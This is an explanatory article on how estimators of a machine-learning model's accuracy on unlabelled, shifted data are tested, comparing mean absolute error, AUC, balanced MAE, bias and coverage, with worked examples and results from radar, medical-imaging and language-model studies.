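# Scoring accuracy estimators by mean absolute error and by AUC for flagging failures

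## What an accuracy estimator produces and how the two metrics score it

An accuracy estimator is a procedure that predicts how often a machine-learning model is right on data without labels, where a label is the correct answer to one input. The model being assessed, called the monitored model, might be an image classifier in a hospital, a radar detector on a coast or a language model that answers questions from the public. Its developers will normally have measured its accuracy on a labelled test set before release. Once the model is in use, new cameras, new customers or rougher weather cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it now receives, and accuracy tends to fall below the measured value.

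Fresh labels would show how far accuracy has fallen, but they are often missing, late or too expensive. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can check in real time where an uncooperative ship is, so annotators have to confirm radar echoes by hand, from other sources or after the event. For licence-plate readers, labelling every passing car would be very expensive and would still miss much of the variety of light and weather, according to *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020). *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies that do pay for labels prefer to use them for training, so the test set drifts out of date. A second model can replace the human judge of a language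 model's output, but its cost grows with traffic, so most traffic goes unjudged, as *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) points out.

People use these estimates in two ways. They report an accuracy figure ("the classifier is right on about 84% of this month's scans"), and they flag failures, meaning single answers that are probably wrong or whole datasets on which the model has become too unreliable. Taskazan and colleagues observe that only the relative ranking of a model's outputs matters for diagnosis, while estimating accuracy requires the values themselves to be correct. Mean absolute error (MAE) therefore measures how far estimated accuracy is from true accuracy, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the estimates rank failures below successes.

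### Estimates from the monitored model's own confidence

A classifier usually outputs a probability for every possible answer, and the highest of them is its confidence in the answer it gives. The simplest estimator, average confidence, takes the mean of the confidences $c_i$ over the $n$ unlabelled inputs:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

How close average confidence comes to the true accuracy depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities of being right and observed accuracy. If a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are correct. The expected calibration error is a common measure of departures from this ideal. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its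 bin. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested AI models on medical examination questions and case vignettes, found a large gap for one model, Laya. Laya gave its chosen answers a mean probability of 0.716, so average confidence would have put its accuracy at 71.6%, but only 9.6% of the answers were correct.

That case is extreme, but average confidence typically overestimates accuracy under distribution shift. Zang and colleagues explain this overestimate geometrically. They prove that the error rate implied by average confidence equals a distance between the model's output probabilities and the labels it predicts, and that no other set of labels lies closer. Average confidence thus compares the model's outputs with the labels most favorable to it. This explains only a tendency, because an underconfident model would still yield an estimate below its true accuracy.

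There are two standard repairs, and both need a validation set, labelled data from before the shift that played no part in training. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In the version of Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, the constant is the one that makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the validation set. Difference of confidences leaves the probabilities alone and subtracts the gap seen in validation, where $\bar{c}$ is a mean confidence and $A_{\text{val}}$ the validation accuracy:

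$$\hat{A}_{\text{DoC}} = \bar{c}_{\text{new}} - (\bar{c}_{\text{val}} - A_{\text{val}})$$

If mean confidence is 95% and accuracy is 90% in validation, the gap is 5 points, so new data with a mean confidence of 88% get an estimated accuracy of 83%. A correction learned on old data has to hold on new data, and how much it helps varies. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that temperature scaling cut the typical error of average confidence from 18.1 points to 6.0 on natural variants of ImageNet, a large image collection. Applying the difference of confidences as well lowered the error only to 5.8.

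The same paper introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which gives up on reading confidence as a probability. ATC needs only a score $s$ that tends to be higher for right answers. This can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on few answers. The validation set fixes a threshold $t$ such that the share of answers below it equals the validation error rate, and the estimate is the share of new answers at or above it:

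$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[s_j < t] = 1 - A_{\text{val}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

Here $m$ is the number of validation answers and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model errs on 120 of 1,000 validation answers. The threshold sits just above the 120th lowest score. If 110 of 500 new answers fall below it, ATC estimates an error rate of 22% and an accuracy of 78%. The 120 validation answers below the threshold need not be the 120 wrong ones. ATC matches only the counts, so a correct answer below the threshold can offset a wrong one above it.

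It works surprisingly well for something so crude. Garg and colleagues got the error down to 0.8 points on the ImageNet variants. On test sets with novel subpopulations, such as kinds of animal absent from the training images, the error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, still lower than with the alternatives they tried.

### A second model that predicts correctness

Another approach is to train a separate model that predicts, answer by answer, whether the monitored model is right. Its output $\hat{p}_i$ is a correctness score, and the mean of the scores is the accuracy estimate:

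$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i$$

Taskazan and colleagues build a simple accuracy estimator, which they call a performance predictor. They sort labelled answers into equal-width bins by confidence and record the accuracy in each bin. Each new answer then receives the accuracy of its bin as its score. If answers in the top bin were right 95% of the time and answers in a low bin 50%, a new set with 60% of its answers in the top bin and 40% in the low one has an estimated accuracy of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77%. Importance reweighting, a baseline in several later papers, multiplies each validation error by the ratio of new to old answers in its confidence bin. It gives the same estimate when both methods use the same bins and the same labelled data.

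Later predictors use richer inputs. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro work with language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step, summarize these values in up to 17 statistics, and train a small classifier on answers whose correctness is known. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, place learned reference points in the space of the model's raw outputs. Each point raises or lowers the predicted probability of correctness for answers near it. Training stops only when the mean score on the validation set is within 0.00001 of the true accuracy there, which ties the individual scores to the overall figure. The predictor can also be a full language model. In one set of comparisons in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), such predictors had no systematic advantage when judging the model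 they were built from. If that holds more widely, a predictor built from a different model loses little.

Deng and Zheng estimate accuracy without scoring individual answers. They alter the backgrounds, colours and angles of labelled images to make thousands of synthetic datasets, compute the classifier's accuracy on each, and fit a regression that predicts accuracy from a description of the dataset. In the simplest version, the description is the statistical distance $d$ between the new images and the training images, and the estimate is a linear function of it, $\hat{A} = w_1 d + w_0$. For a classifier of handwritten digits, this estimate was 26.3% on photographed house numbers (true accuracy 25.5%) and 50.1% on postal digits (true accuracy 64.1%). The regression produces only one number per dataset, so it can't identify which answers are wrong.

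### Agreement between models

Agreement needs no confidence at all. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two copies, $h$ and $h'$, gave different answers on unlabelled inputs. The accuracy estimate is one minus that rate:

$$\hat{A} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h'(x_i)]$$

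On several image datasets, the rate at which two networks disagreed was close to their error rate, even though two networks that each err on a share ε of the inputs can disagree on anything from none of them to a share of 2ε. Jiang and colleagues explain this by the calibration of the ensemble, the hypothetical collection of all networks that the training procedure could have produced. For example, on inputs where 80% of these networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog", two networks drawn at random disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the ensemble is calibrated, "cat" is right for 80% of these inputs and "dog" for 20%, so a single network drawn at random is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

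The equality between disagreement and error depends on the ensemble being calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate is most needed, and that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels. A related method doesn't assume this equality. Across many networks, error on new data is often linearly related to error on old data, and disagreement often is too, so the method uses the line for disagreement in place of the line for error. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that, even in a simple theoretical model, whether disagreement follows a line depends on what randomness the two networks share, and that the lines for disagreement and error can have the same slope but different intercepts.

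For language models, the agreement is often between several answers sampled from one model (self-consistency) or between different models. All these versions treat a mistake as a correct answer when every vote repeats it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found such cases in financial question answering, where models gave identical wrong answers to every rewording of a question. Shared mistakes would also produce the pattern in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), where two agreement-based estimators ranked a group of language models almost correctly by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97) but overestimated every model's accuracy, by 10 and 14 points on average.

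Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure agreement between models by degree. They give the first model's answer to a second model, which doesn't generate its own answer, and compute the answer's perplexity. Perplexity is higher when the second model assigns lower probability to the answer's tokens. High perplexity indicates a likely error.

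### The baselines of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the confidence-based methods. Liu and colleagues in 2025 and Zang and colleagues in late 2026 compare their proposals with average confidence, difference of confidences, importance reweighting and ATC. Li and colleagues use temperature scaling, difference of confidences and ATC, which had average errors of 7.3, 10.4 and 4.4 points respectively over 197 distribution shifts. Giving each class its own threshold reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro run 17 versions of ATC, one for each of their statistics. Agreement between two separately trained networks has fared less well. Zang and colleagues describe it, note that detectors with the same training data may make the same errors, and leave it out of their comparison. Self-consistency, the counterpart of the agreement method for language models, is the main baseline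 in *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026).

None of the old methods is reliably the best. In the results of Liu and colleagues, ATC beats average confidence on a re-collected set of small photographs (1.3 points of error against 4.8) but loses to it on Amazon reviews (5.9 against 3.7). Garg and colleagues proved that something like this has to happen. The same change in the unlabelled inputs can arise because the inputs changed while the rule linking them to labels stayed the same, or because the mix of classes changed while each class looked as before. These two causes imply different error rates for the same model, and unlabelled data is not enough to distinguish them. Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption about the kind of shift, and finding out whether that assumption holds requires testing the estimator on labelled data.

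### Single answers and batches

Such a trial can be run on single instances or on batches. An instance is one input together with the monitored model's answer to it, and it counts as a failure if the answer is wrong. A batch is a set of instances with a single accuracy figure, such as a dataset or a day's traffic, and it counts as a failure if its accuracy is below a limit fixed in advance.

Averaging a correctness predictor's scores for individual answers gives an accuracy estimate for the batch. Suppose it scores four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The mean is 0.70, so the estimate is 70%. If only the answer scored 0.7 is wrong, the true accuracy is 75% and the estimate is 5 points too low. Such errors shrink as batches grow if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and so on for other scores. The mean score then equals the expected share of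 right answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that ATC also fits this description, with each answer scored 0 or 1.

| Estimator | Score for one answer | Accuracy figure for a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | highest class probability | mean of the scores |
| Difference of confidences | confidence minus the validation gap | mean of the scores |
| ATC | 1 at or above the threshold, 0 below | share of ones |
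| Correctness predictor | predicted probability of being right | mean of the scores |
| Two-network agreement | 1 if the networks agree, 0 if not | share of ones |
| Regression on datasets | none | output of the regression |
| Cross-model perplexity | the perplexity | none without a further fit |

Perplexity, in the last row, ranges from 1 upwards without limit, so its mean cannot serve as an accuracy estimate, however well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A fit on labelled data can convert such a signal into an accuracy estimate. Bottman and colleagues ask a language model a compound question directly and again in two steps, and use the agreement between the two results as their signal. To estimate one model's accuracy on a dataset, they fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from average agreement on eleven other models, then apply it to that model's average agreement.

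### Computing the two metrics by hand

Let there be $B$ test batches with true accuracies $A_b$ and estimates $\hat{A}_b$. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two, in percentage points:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |\hat{A}_b - A_b|$$

AUC concerns pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure is scored as less reliable than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting one half. Writing $s_F$ for the score of the failure and $s_H$ for the score of the healthy case,

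$$\text{AUC} = P(s_F < s_H) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_F = s_H)$$

An AUC of 1 means that every failure ranks below every non-failure, and random scores would give 0.5. Many sources call this metric AUROC. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the same formula for answers to a single problem, with the roles of right and wrong answers swapped.

Now take five batches, and let failure mean a true accuracy below 75%.

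| Batch | True accuracy | Estimate | Absolute error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 2 | healthy |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 4 | healthy |
| 3 | 81% | 76% | 5 | healthy |
| 4 | 68% | 78% | 10 | failed |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 10 | failed |

The absolute errors across the five batches add up to 31 points, so the MAE is 6.2 points. To compute the AUC, we compare each of the two failed batches with each of the three healthy ones, which makes six pairs. Batch 5, estimated at 70%, ranks below all three healthy batches, so its three pairs are ordered correctly. Batch 4, at 78%, ranks below batches 1 and 2 but above batch 3, at 76%. Five of the six pairs are ordered correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

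The name AUC, short for area under the curve, comes from another way to compute the same number. Suppose an alarm flags every batch whose estimate is below a threshold. As the threshold rises, the alarm flags batch 5 first, then batch 3 (a false alarm), then batch 4, then the rest. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of failed batches flagged against the share of healthy batches flagged. Here its height is 1/2 until a third of the healthy batches are flagged, and 1 after that. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6.

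The AUC of 5/6 is batch-level, but most published AUCs are instance-level, even when the MAE reported with them is for batches. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use AUC to measure how well each entropy statistic separates wrong answers from right ones, and MAE to measure how close the estimates come to the accuracy on whole benchmarks. Bottman and colleagues report an MAE of 3.0 points for estimates of models' accuracy on datasets, but the AUC gain of 0.09 to 0.16 they report from adding their signal to self-consistency is for single questions. Gorbett and Jana report an instance-level AUC of 0.73 for cross-model perplexity on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 0.59 for the monitored model's own entropy, and don't estimate batch accuracy. In the four-answer batch above, the wrong answer ranks below two of the three right ones, so the instance-level AUC is 2/3. This can't be compared with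 the 5/6 for the five batches, because one counts pairs of answers and the other counts pairs of batches.

In some papers, AUC is instead the quantity being estimated. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) estimates the AUC of the classifiers it monitors, which measures how well a classifier separates, say, patients who will need admission from those who will not. Li and colleagues also estimate classifiers' AUC, and their MAE of 6.04 for AUC is the average error of those estimates. It does not measure how well their method would rank failures.

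## Setting up the test and measuring the error of the estimates

A test of an accuracy estimator needs many labelled batches, because each batch gives only one comparison between an estimated accuracy and a true one. The choice of batches can change which estimator has the lower error. Liu and colleagues tested ATC and their own estimator, ALSA, on re-collected versions of three well-known image collections and on Office-31, a collection with pictures from three sources. On the re-collected images, ATC's errors were 1.3, 4.6 and 0.8 points and ALSA's were 1.2, 4.2 and 3.2, so a test on these alone would have favoured ATC, with an average error of 2.2 points against 2.9. On Office-31, ATC's error was 41.6 points and ALSA's was 7.8.

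### Designing the test

The design therefore starts with a list of the shifts the monitored model will encounter in use, and batches for each. For a classifier of medical images, the list might include new scanners, new hospitals and a change in how common the disease is. Artificial changes such as blur and noise are very easy to produce, so they tend to outnumber real ones. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on 197 shifts, of which 190 were corruptions of small photographs and seven were collections of skin images from other institutions. They averaged within each of their three tasks before averaging across tasks, so the seven real collections still counted for a third of the overall average.

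The estimator then has to be fitted without some kinds of shift. An estimator fitted on blurred images should do well on blurred images, but that reveals little about how it would do on images from a new camera. The data have to be split according to the shift, for example by scanner, because a random split of scans from one scanner leaves the same scanner on both sides. For brain lesions, Li and colleagues used 88 scans from one scanner to train the model and fit the estimator, and kept 565 scans from twelve other scanners for the test. They also made 83 artificial shifts by transforming the validation scans, which they had used for the fitting.

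Their tool, MOVAL, which they described in October 2026, can predict the Dice score, a measure of the overlap between the model's outline of a lesion and an expert's. For brain lesions, its MAE was 2.1 points on the artificial shifts and 25.5 on the twelve other scanners. For prostate scans, the two kinds of test gave almost the same error (1.7 and 1.6 points), so artificial shifts don't always understate the error, but testing on real scanners was needed to show that they did for brain lesions.

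Choosing between methods is also a form of fitting. MOVAL averages three estimators, and Li and colleagues use different sets of three for different tasks and metrics. Anyone making such a choice needs separate batches that are not reused in the test.

Annotators then label a random sample of each batch. If they label mostly doubtful cases instead, the measured accuracy is too low, and a good estimator will seem to overestimate accuracy.

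The tester also has to set the failure limit before seeing any results. Batch-level AUC depends on this limit, but MAE doesn't. In the earlier example of five batches, a limit of 75% gave two failures and an AUC of 5/6. If the tester raises the limit to 85%, the batch with a true accuracy of 81% also counts as a failure. All three failures now have lower estimates (76%, 78% and 70%) than the two healthy batches (90% and 84%), so the AUC rises to 1 even though the estimates are the same. The limit should come from the application, for example the accuracy below which a hospital would stop using the classifier.

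Finally, the test needs a trivial reference: an "estimator" that ignores the new data and always reports the accuracy measured before deployment, $A_{\text{val}}$. Its MAE is the average size of the change in accuracy:

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |A_{\text{val}} - A_b|$$

If the model in the five-batch example had 90% accuracy before deployment, the reference is off by 2, 2, 9, 22 and 30 points, and its MAE is 13.0. The estimator's MAE of 6.2 improves on that. If accuracy had moved by only 3 points on average, an MAE of 6.2 would be worse than not estimating. The reference gives every batch the same value, so all pairs tie and its AUC is 0.5.

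Published comparisons tend to leave this reference out. Neither Zang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include a constant among their baselines, so their tables rank the methods without showing how large the error of a constant estimate would be.

### The noise in measured accuracy

The "true" accuracy in such a test is itself a measurement from a limited number of labels. If the model is right on a share $A$ of a large batch and annotators label $n$ instances at random, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

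$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy and 100 labels, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 points. Even if an estimator is perfect and reports exactly 80%, the measured accuracy might be 77% in one batch and 85% in another, and these differences count as errors of the estimator. The sampling errors are roughly normal, so their mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times their standard deviation. The perfect estimator therefore has an MAE of about 3.2 points.

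| Labels per batch | Standard error at 80% accuracy | MAE of a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Only more labels per batch can lower this floor; adding batches just makes the MAE more precise. Even if annotators label every instance in a small batch, so that its accuracy is certain, an estimator based only on each answer's probability of being right will still have some error, because those probabilities don't determine whether each answer is right.

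Published test sets are sometimes small enough for this to matter. The seven skin-image collections in the MOVAL study range from 200 to 12,413 images. At 80% accuracy, the floor would be 2.3 points for the smallest and 0.3 for the largest. MOVAL's MAE over the seven was 3.9 points, so label noise alone could produce an error more than half that size on the smallest collection.

Noise also makes estimators look more alike than they are. For example, two estimators whose real errors scatter around zero with standard deviations of 3 and 6 points have true MAEs of 2.4 and 4.8. Because the variances of independent errors add, label noise with a standard deviation of 4 points raises the standard deviations to $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and $\sqrt{36+16} \approx 7.2$, and the measured MAEs to 4.0 and 5.8. The better estimator's true MAE is half the other's, but its measured MAE is only about 30% lower.

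The root mean square error (RMSE) handles the noise more conveniently. One squares the errors, averages them and takes the root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\hat{A}_b - A_b)^2}$$

Sampling noise in the labeled accuracy adds its variance to the squared RMSE if it is independent of the estimator's error, so the tester can subtract it. With 100 labels per batch and accuracy near 80%, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the measured RMSE is 5 points, the estimator's own RMSE is then about $\sqrt{25 - 16} = 3$ points. The noise can't be removed from MAE by such a simple subtraction.

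Another remedy is to draw the test batches repeatedly. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, drew 50 test sets of 1,000 chest x-rays for each strength of shift and averaged the true and estimated values. The averages show clearly how an estimator responds to a given shift, but not how far off it would be on a single set of 1,000 images, and a single set is all a hospital has when it checks one month's scans. Measured accuracy on a set of that size has a standard error of more than a percentage point.

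Label noise can also put batches on the wrong side of the failure limit. With a limit of 75% and 100 labels per batch, a batch whose real accuracy is 77% will count as a failure roughly one time in four, so batches near the limit need more labels than those far from it.

### When failures are rare

Most models work most of the time, so a realistic test has many healthy batches and few failed ones. An ordinary average of the errors therefore gives the failed batches little weight. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on 95 batches and 50% on the other five. The trivial reference, which always estimates 90%, is exactly right on the 95 healthy batches and 40 points too high on the five failed ones. Its MAE is 5 × 40 / 100 = 2 points, which looks excellent even though it misses every failure.

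An estimator that is always 3 points too low reports 87% for the healthy batches and 47% for the failed ones, so anyone reading its output would notice the five failures. Its MAE is 3 points, which is worse than the constant's. RMSE ranks the estimator as better, at 3.0 points against 8.9 for the constant, because squaring gives the constant's five large errors more weight.

A more direct correction is to average within groups of similar true accuracy first and then give each group the same weight. With $G$ non-empty groups $\mathcal{B}_1, \dots, \mathcal{B}_G$, the balanced MAE is

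$$\text{balanced MAE} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_g|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_g} |\hat{A}_b - A_b|$$

The constant answer of 90% has an error of 0 points in the healthy group and 40 in the failed group, so its balanced MAE is 20 points. The estimator that is always 3 points too low still has a balanced MAE of 3 points.

Zang and colleagues made this their main metric in the radar study of November 2026 for the same reason, because ordinary MAE barely reflects errors in hard conditions when most conditions are easy. Their data come from a coastal radar at Yantai in China, which recorded echoes every hour for three days in November 2022, while the sea varied between states 2 and 5 on the usual roughness scale. Each of the 71 recordings lasts 65.5 seconds. They show passing cargo ships and two steel buoys, and the researchers added a simulated target. They picked two recordings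 from each sea state, trained a separate detector on each of the eight, and tested each detector on the other 70 recordings, which they treated as unlabelled batches. This gave 8 × 70 = 560 estimates, which they sorted into intervals by the detector's true error rate.

The paper's own method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), matches the detector's predicted probabilities on the new data to a set of labels with the class proportions seen before deployment, keeping the total difference between them as small as possible. The average difference across the matched pairs is the estimated error rate. A thresholded version instead uses the share of pairs whose difference exceeds a limit learned in validation, much as ATC does with confidence. The detectors either separated targets from background (two classes) or also identified the type of target (up to five classes).

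| Estimator | Balanced MAE, two classes | Balanced MAE, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Importance reweighting | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Thresholded POT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The four older methods made larger errors as the detector's true error rate rose, so they were least accurate on the recordings where the operator most needed a warning. A bound from the same study helps explain the gap. If 10% of the radar cells contain a target and the detector reports targets in 40% of all cells, at least 30% of its answers are wrong, however high its confidence scores are. Average confidence does not account for this mismatch and can stay close to 100%. Zang and colleagues prove that POT's estimated error rate is at least half the mismatch, or 15% here, provided the class proportions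 have not changed.

That condition limits what the result means. The recordings differ in sea state, and none was designed to break the assumption about class proportions, as recordings from a coast with far more shipping might. The 560 estimates also share the same 71 recordings from one radar over three days, so they are far from independent. Methods of this type have done less well on other data. Liu and colleagues tested a close relative, confidence optimal transport, which beat average confidence on Office-31 (11.4 points of error against 38.7) but lost to it on re-collected ImageNet images (9.6 against 3.6). It seems to do best when the shift is severe, and balanced MAE favors methods with that strength.

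Balanced MAE gives rare conditions far more weight than they have in use, so it doesn't show the error to expect on an ordinary day. An interval with a single batch counts as much as an interval with sixty, so one badly labelled batch can move the result by several points. The result also depends on the number and width of the intervals, which the tester should fix together with the failure limit. Reporting ordinary and balanced MAE side by side is easy, and a large gap between them is a sign that the errors are concentrated in the rare batches.

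### The direction of the error

MAE treats an estimate that is 10 points too high and one that is 10 points too low as equally bad. The signed error keeps the direction, and its mean is the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\hat{A}_b - A_b)$$

In the five-batch example, the signed errors are −2, −4, −5, +10 and +10, so the bias is only +1.8 points. On average, the estimator is 3.7 points too low on the healthy batches and 10 points too high on the failed ones, so its estimates lie closer together than the true accuracies. It's worth reporting the bias for healthy and failed batches separately because the overall average doesn't show this pattern.

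Flühmann and colleagues produced this pattern in an experiment. They added two white bars to chest x-rays so that the bars usually appeared with the disease, and trained a classifier that could use the bars as a shortcut. The shortcut gave the right answer in 80% of the training images, and they varied that share from 0% to 100% in the test sets. When the shortcut stopped working, the estimates fell by less than the classifier's performance did, so they were too high. The estimates were too low when the shortcut worked more often than in training.

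Overestimates usually do more harm than underestimates. If an estimate is too low, someone labels a sample, finds that the model is fine and has lost a few hours. If it is too high, nobody checks, and the model goes on giving wrong answers. Underestimates do harm too when they lead straight to retraining or to switching off a useful system. Zang and colleagues warn that unnecessary updates of a radar detector raise maintenance costs and can do damage when the new training labels are wrong.

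One way to avoid overestimates is to compute a lower bound on accuracy. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, build on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg called disagreement discrepancy. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the monitored model on old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic stands in for the worst case: a set of true labels that fits everything known about the old data and makes the model look as bad as possible on the new. The upper bound on the new error rate is

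$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}}) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

where $D$ is the share of inputs on which the critic and the model disagree, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Say the old error rate is 10% and the critic disagrees with the model on 25% of the new inputs and 3% of the old. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 3.4 points. The error rate is then at most 10 + 22 + 3.4 = 35.4%, and the accuracy at least 64.6%.

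Where new inputs resemble old ones, the critic has to agree and disagree with the model on nearly the same data. Mishra and Liu argue that this makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. Their version, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), trains another classifier to tell new inputs from old and gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that look old. Both bounds assume that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's labels. ODD also assumes that, where the old and new data overlap, the model does no worse on the new data.

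Mishra and Liu report two quantities besides MAE to judge a bound. Coverage is the share of batches on which the reported accuracy is no higher than the true one. The error among overestimates is the MAE over the remaining batches, which shows how far the bound overshoots when it fails. The table gives their results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which are meant to make the network represent old and new data similarly. The critics in the table take the model's raw outputs as input.

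| Method | MAE | Coverage | Error among overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 9.9% | 11.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.5% | 12.3 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 28.6% | 8.2 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.0 | 25.3% | 8.6 |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 98.9% | 1.7 |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93.4% | 2.9 |
| ODD without the last term | 9.4 | 49.5% | 8.0 |

ATC has the lowest MAE and overestimates accuracy on 71% of the batches, by 8.2 points on average. ODD's MAE is almost twice as high, but it overestimates on fewer than 7% of the batches, by an average of 2.9 points. ATC's estimates are about 5 points too high on average, since its overestimates contribute 0.714 × 8.2 = 5.9 points to its MAE of 6.6 and its underestimates contribute the other 0.8. ODD's estimates are about 11.5 points too low on average. ATC is the better choice for estimating the most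 likely accuracy, with a correction for its bias if there are labelled batches to learn it from. One of the bounds is more suitable when a minimum accuracy has to be guaranteed.

Coverage means little on its own, since an estimator that always reports 0% accuracy has perfect coverage. Disagreement discrepancy comes close to this when its critic works on the network's internal features instead of its outputs, with 100% coverage and an MAE of 28.4 points. A point estimate shouldn't aim for 100% coverage either, because an unbiased one with symmetric errors is above the true accuracy half the time. A bound's coverage should match its stated probability. With $\delta = 0.01$, ODD should have reached 99% if its assumptions had held, but it reached 93.4%. For models trained with domain-adversarial methods, its coverage was only 73.3%, and its overestimates averaged 7.4 points. Such training can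 make new data look familiar even where the model does badly on it, which leads ODD to overestimate its accuracy.

Label noise also affects coverage. A bound of 78% is valid for a batch with 80% accuracy, but with 100 labels the measured accuracy will fall below 78% about a quarter of the time, and the test will wrongly count a violation.

### Errors inside classes and metrics other than accuracy

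An estimator can get the overall accuracy right and still be wrong about every class. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of images "benign" and 10% "malignant", and is right on 88% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 70 = 86.2%. An estimator that estimates these group accuracies at 90% and 52% gets the same overall figure, 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 52 = 86.2%. The MAE is zero, although the estimate for the malignant group is 18 points too low. If the classifier's answers on a later batch divide evenly between the two labels, the true accuracy is 79% and the estimate is 71%, an error of 8 points.

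The signs in this example are typical. Li and colleagues observe that models trained on unbalanced data are overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and that a single correction for all classes can correct the total while widening the gap between classes. To test this, they trained a classifier on ten classes of small photographs, with 100 times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest. They then tested it only on images from the two rarest classes. ATC's error rose from 4.1 points to 23.1. With a separate threshold for each predicted class, it rose from 3.5 to 15.7, which is better but still far from usable.

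In medicine, accuracy is often the wrong quantity to estimate. Brain lesions fill so little of a scan that a model that finds none of them can still be right about almost every point in the image. On the twelve unfamiliar scanners, MOVAL's estimate of accuracy was off by 0.1 points, and the estimate from unadjusted confidence was off by 0.2. The trivial reference would probably have done about as well, because accuracy was close to 100% on all of them. MOVAL's estimate of sensitivity, the share of real lesion tissue that the model finds, was off by 29.3 points on the same scans.

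Estimating such metrics requires more than one number per batch. For classifiers that answer yes or no, Flühmann and colleagues use a version of ATC that learns separate thresholds for positive and negative answers. The share of positive answers with confidence above the first threshold estimates the precision, which is the share of positive answers that are right. The second threshold gives the same estimate for negative answers. Suppose a classifier gives 200 positive and 800 negative answers, and the method estimates that 80% of the positive answers and 95% of the negative answers are right. This implies 160 true positives, 40 false positives, 760 true negatives and 40 false negatives. The estimated accuracy is 92%, and the estimated sensitivity is 160 / (160 + 40) = 80%.

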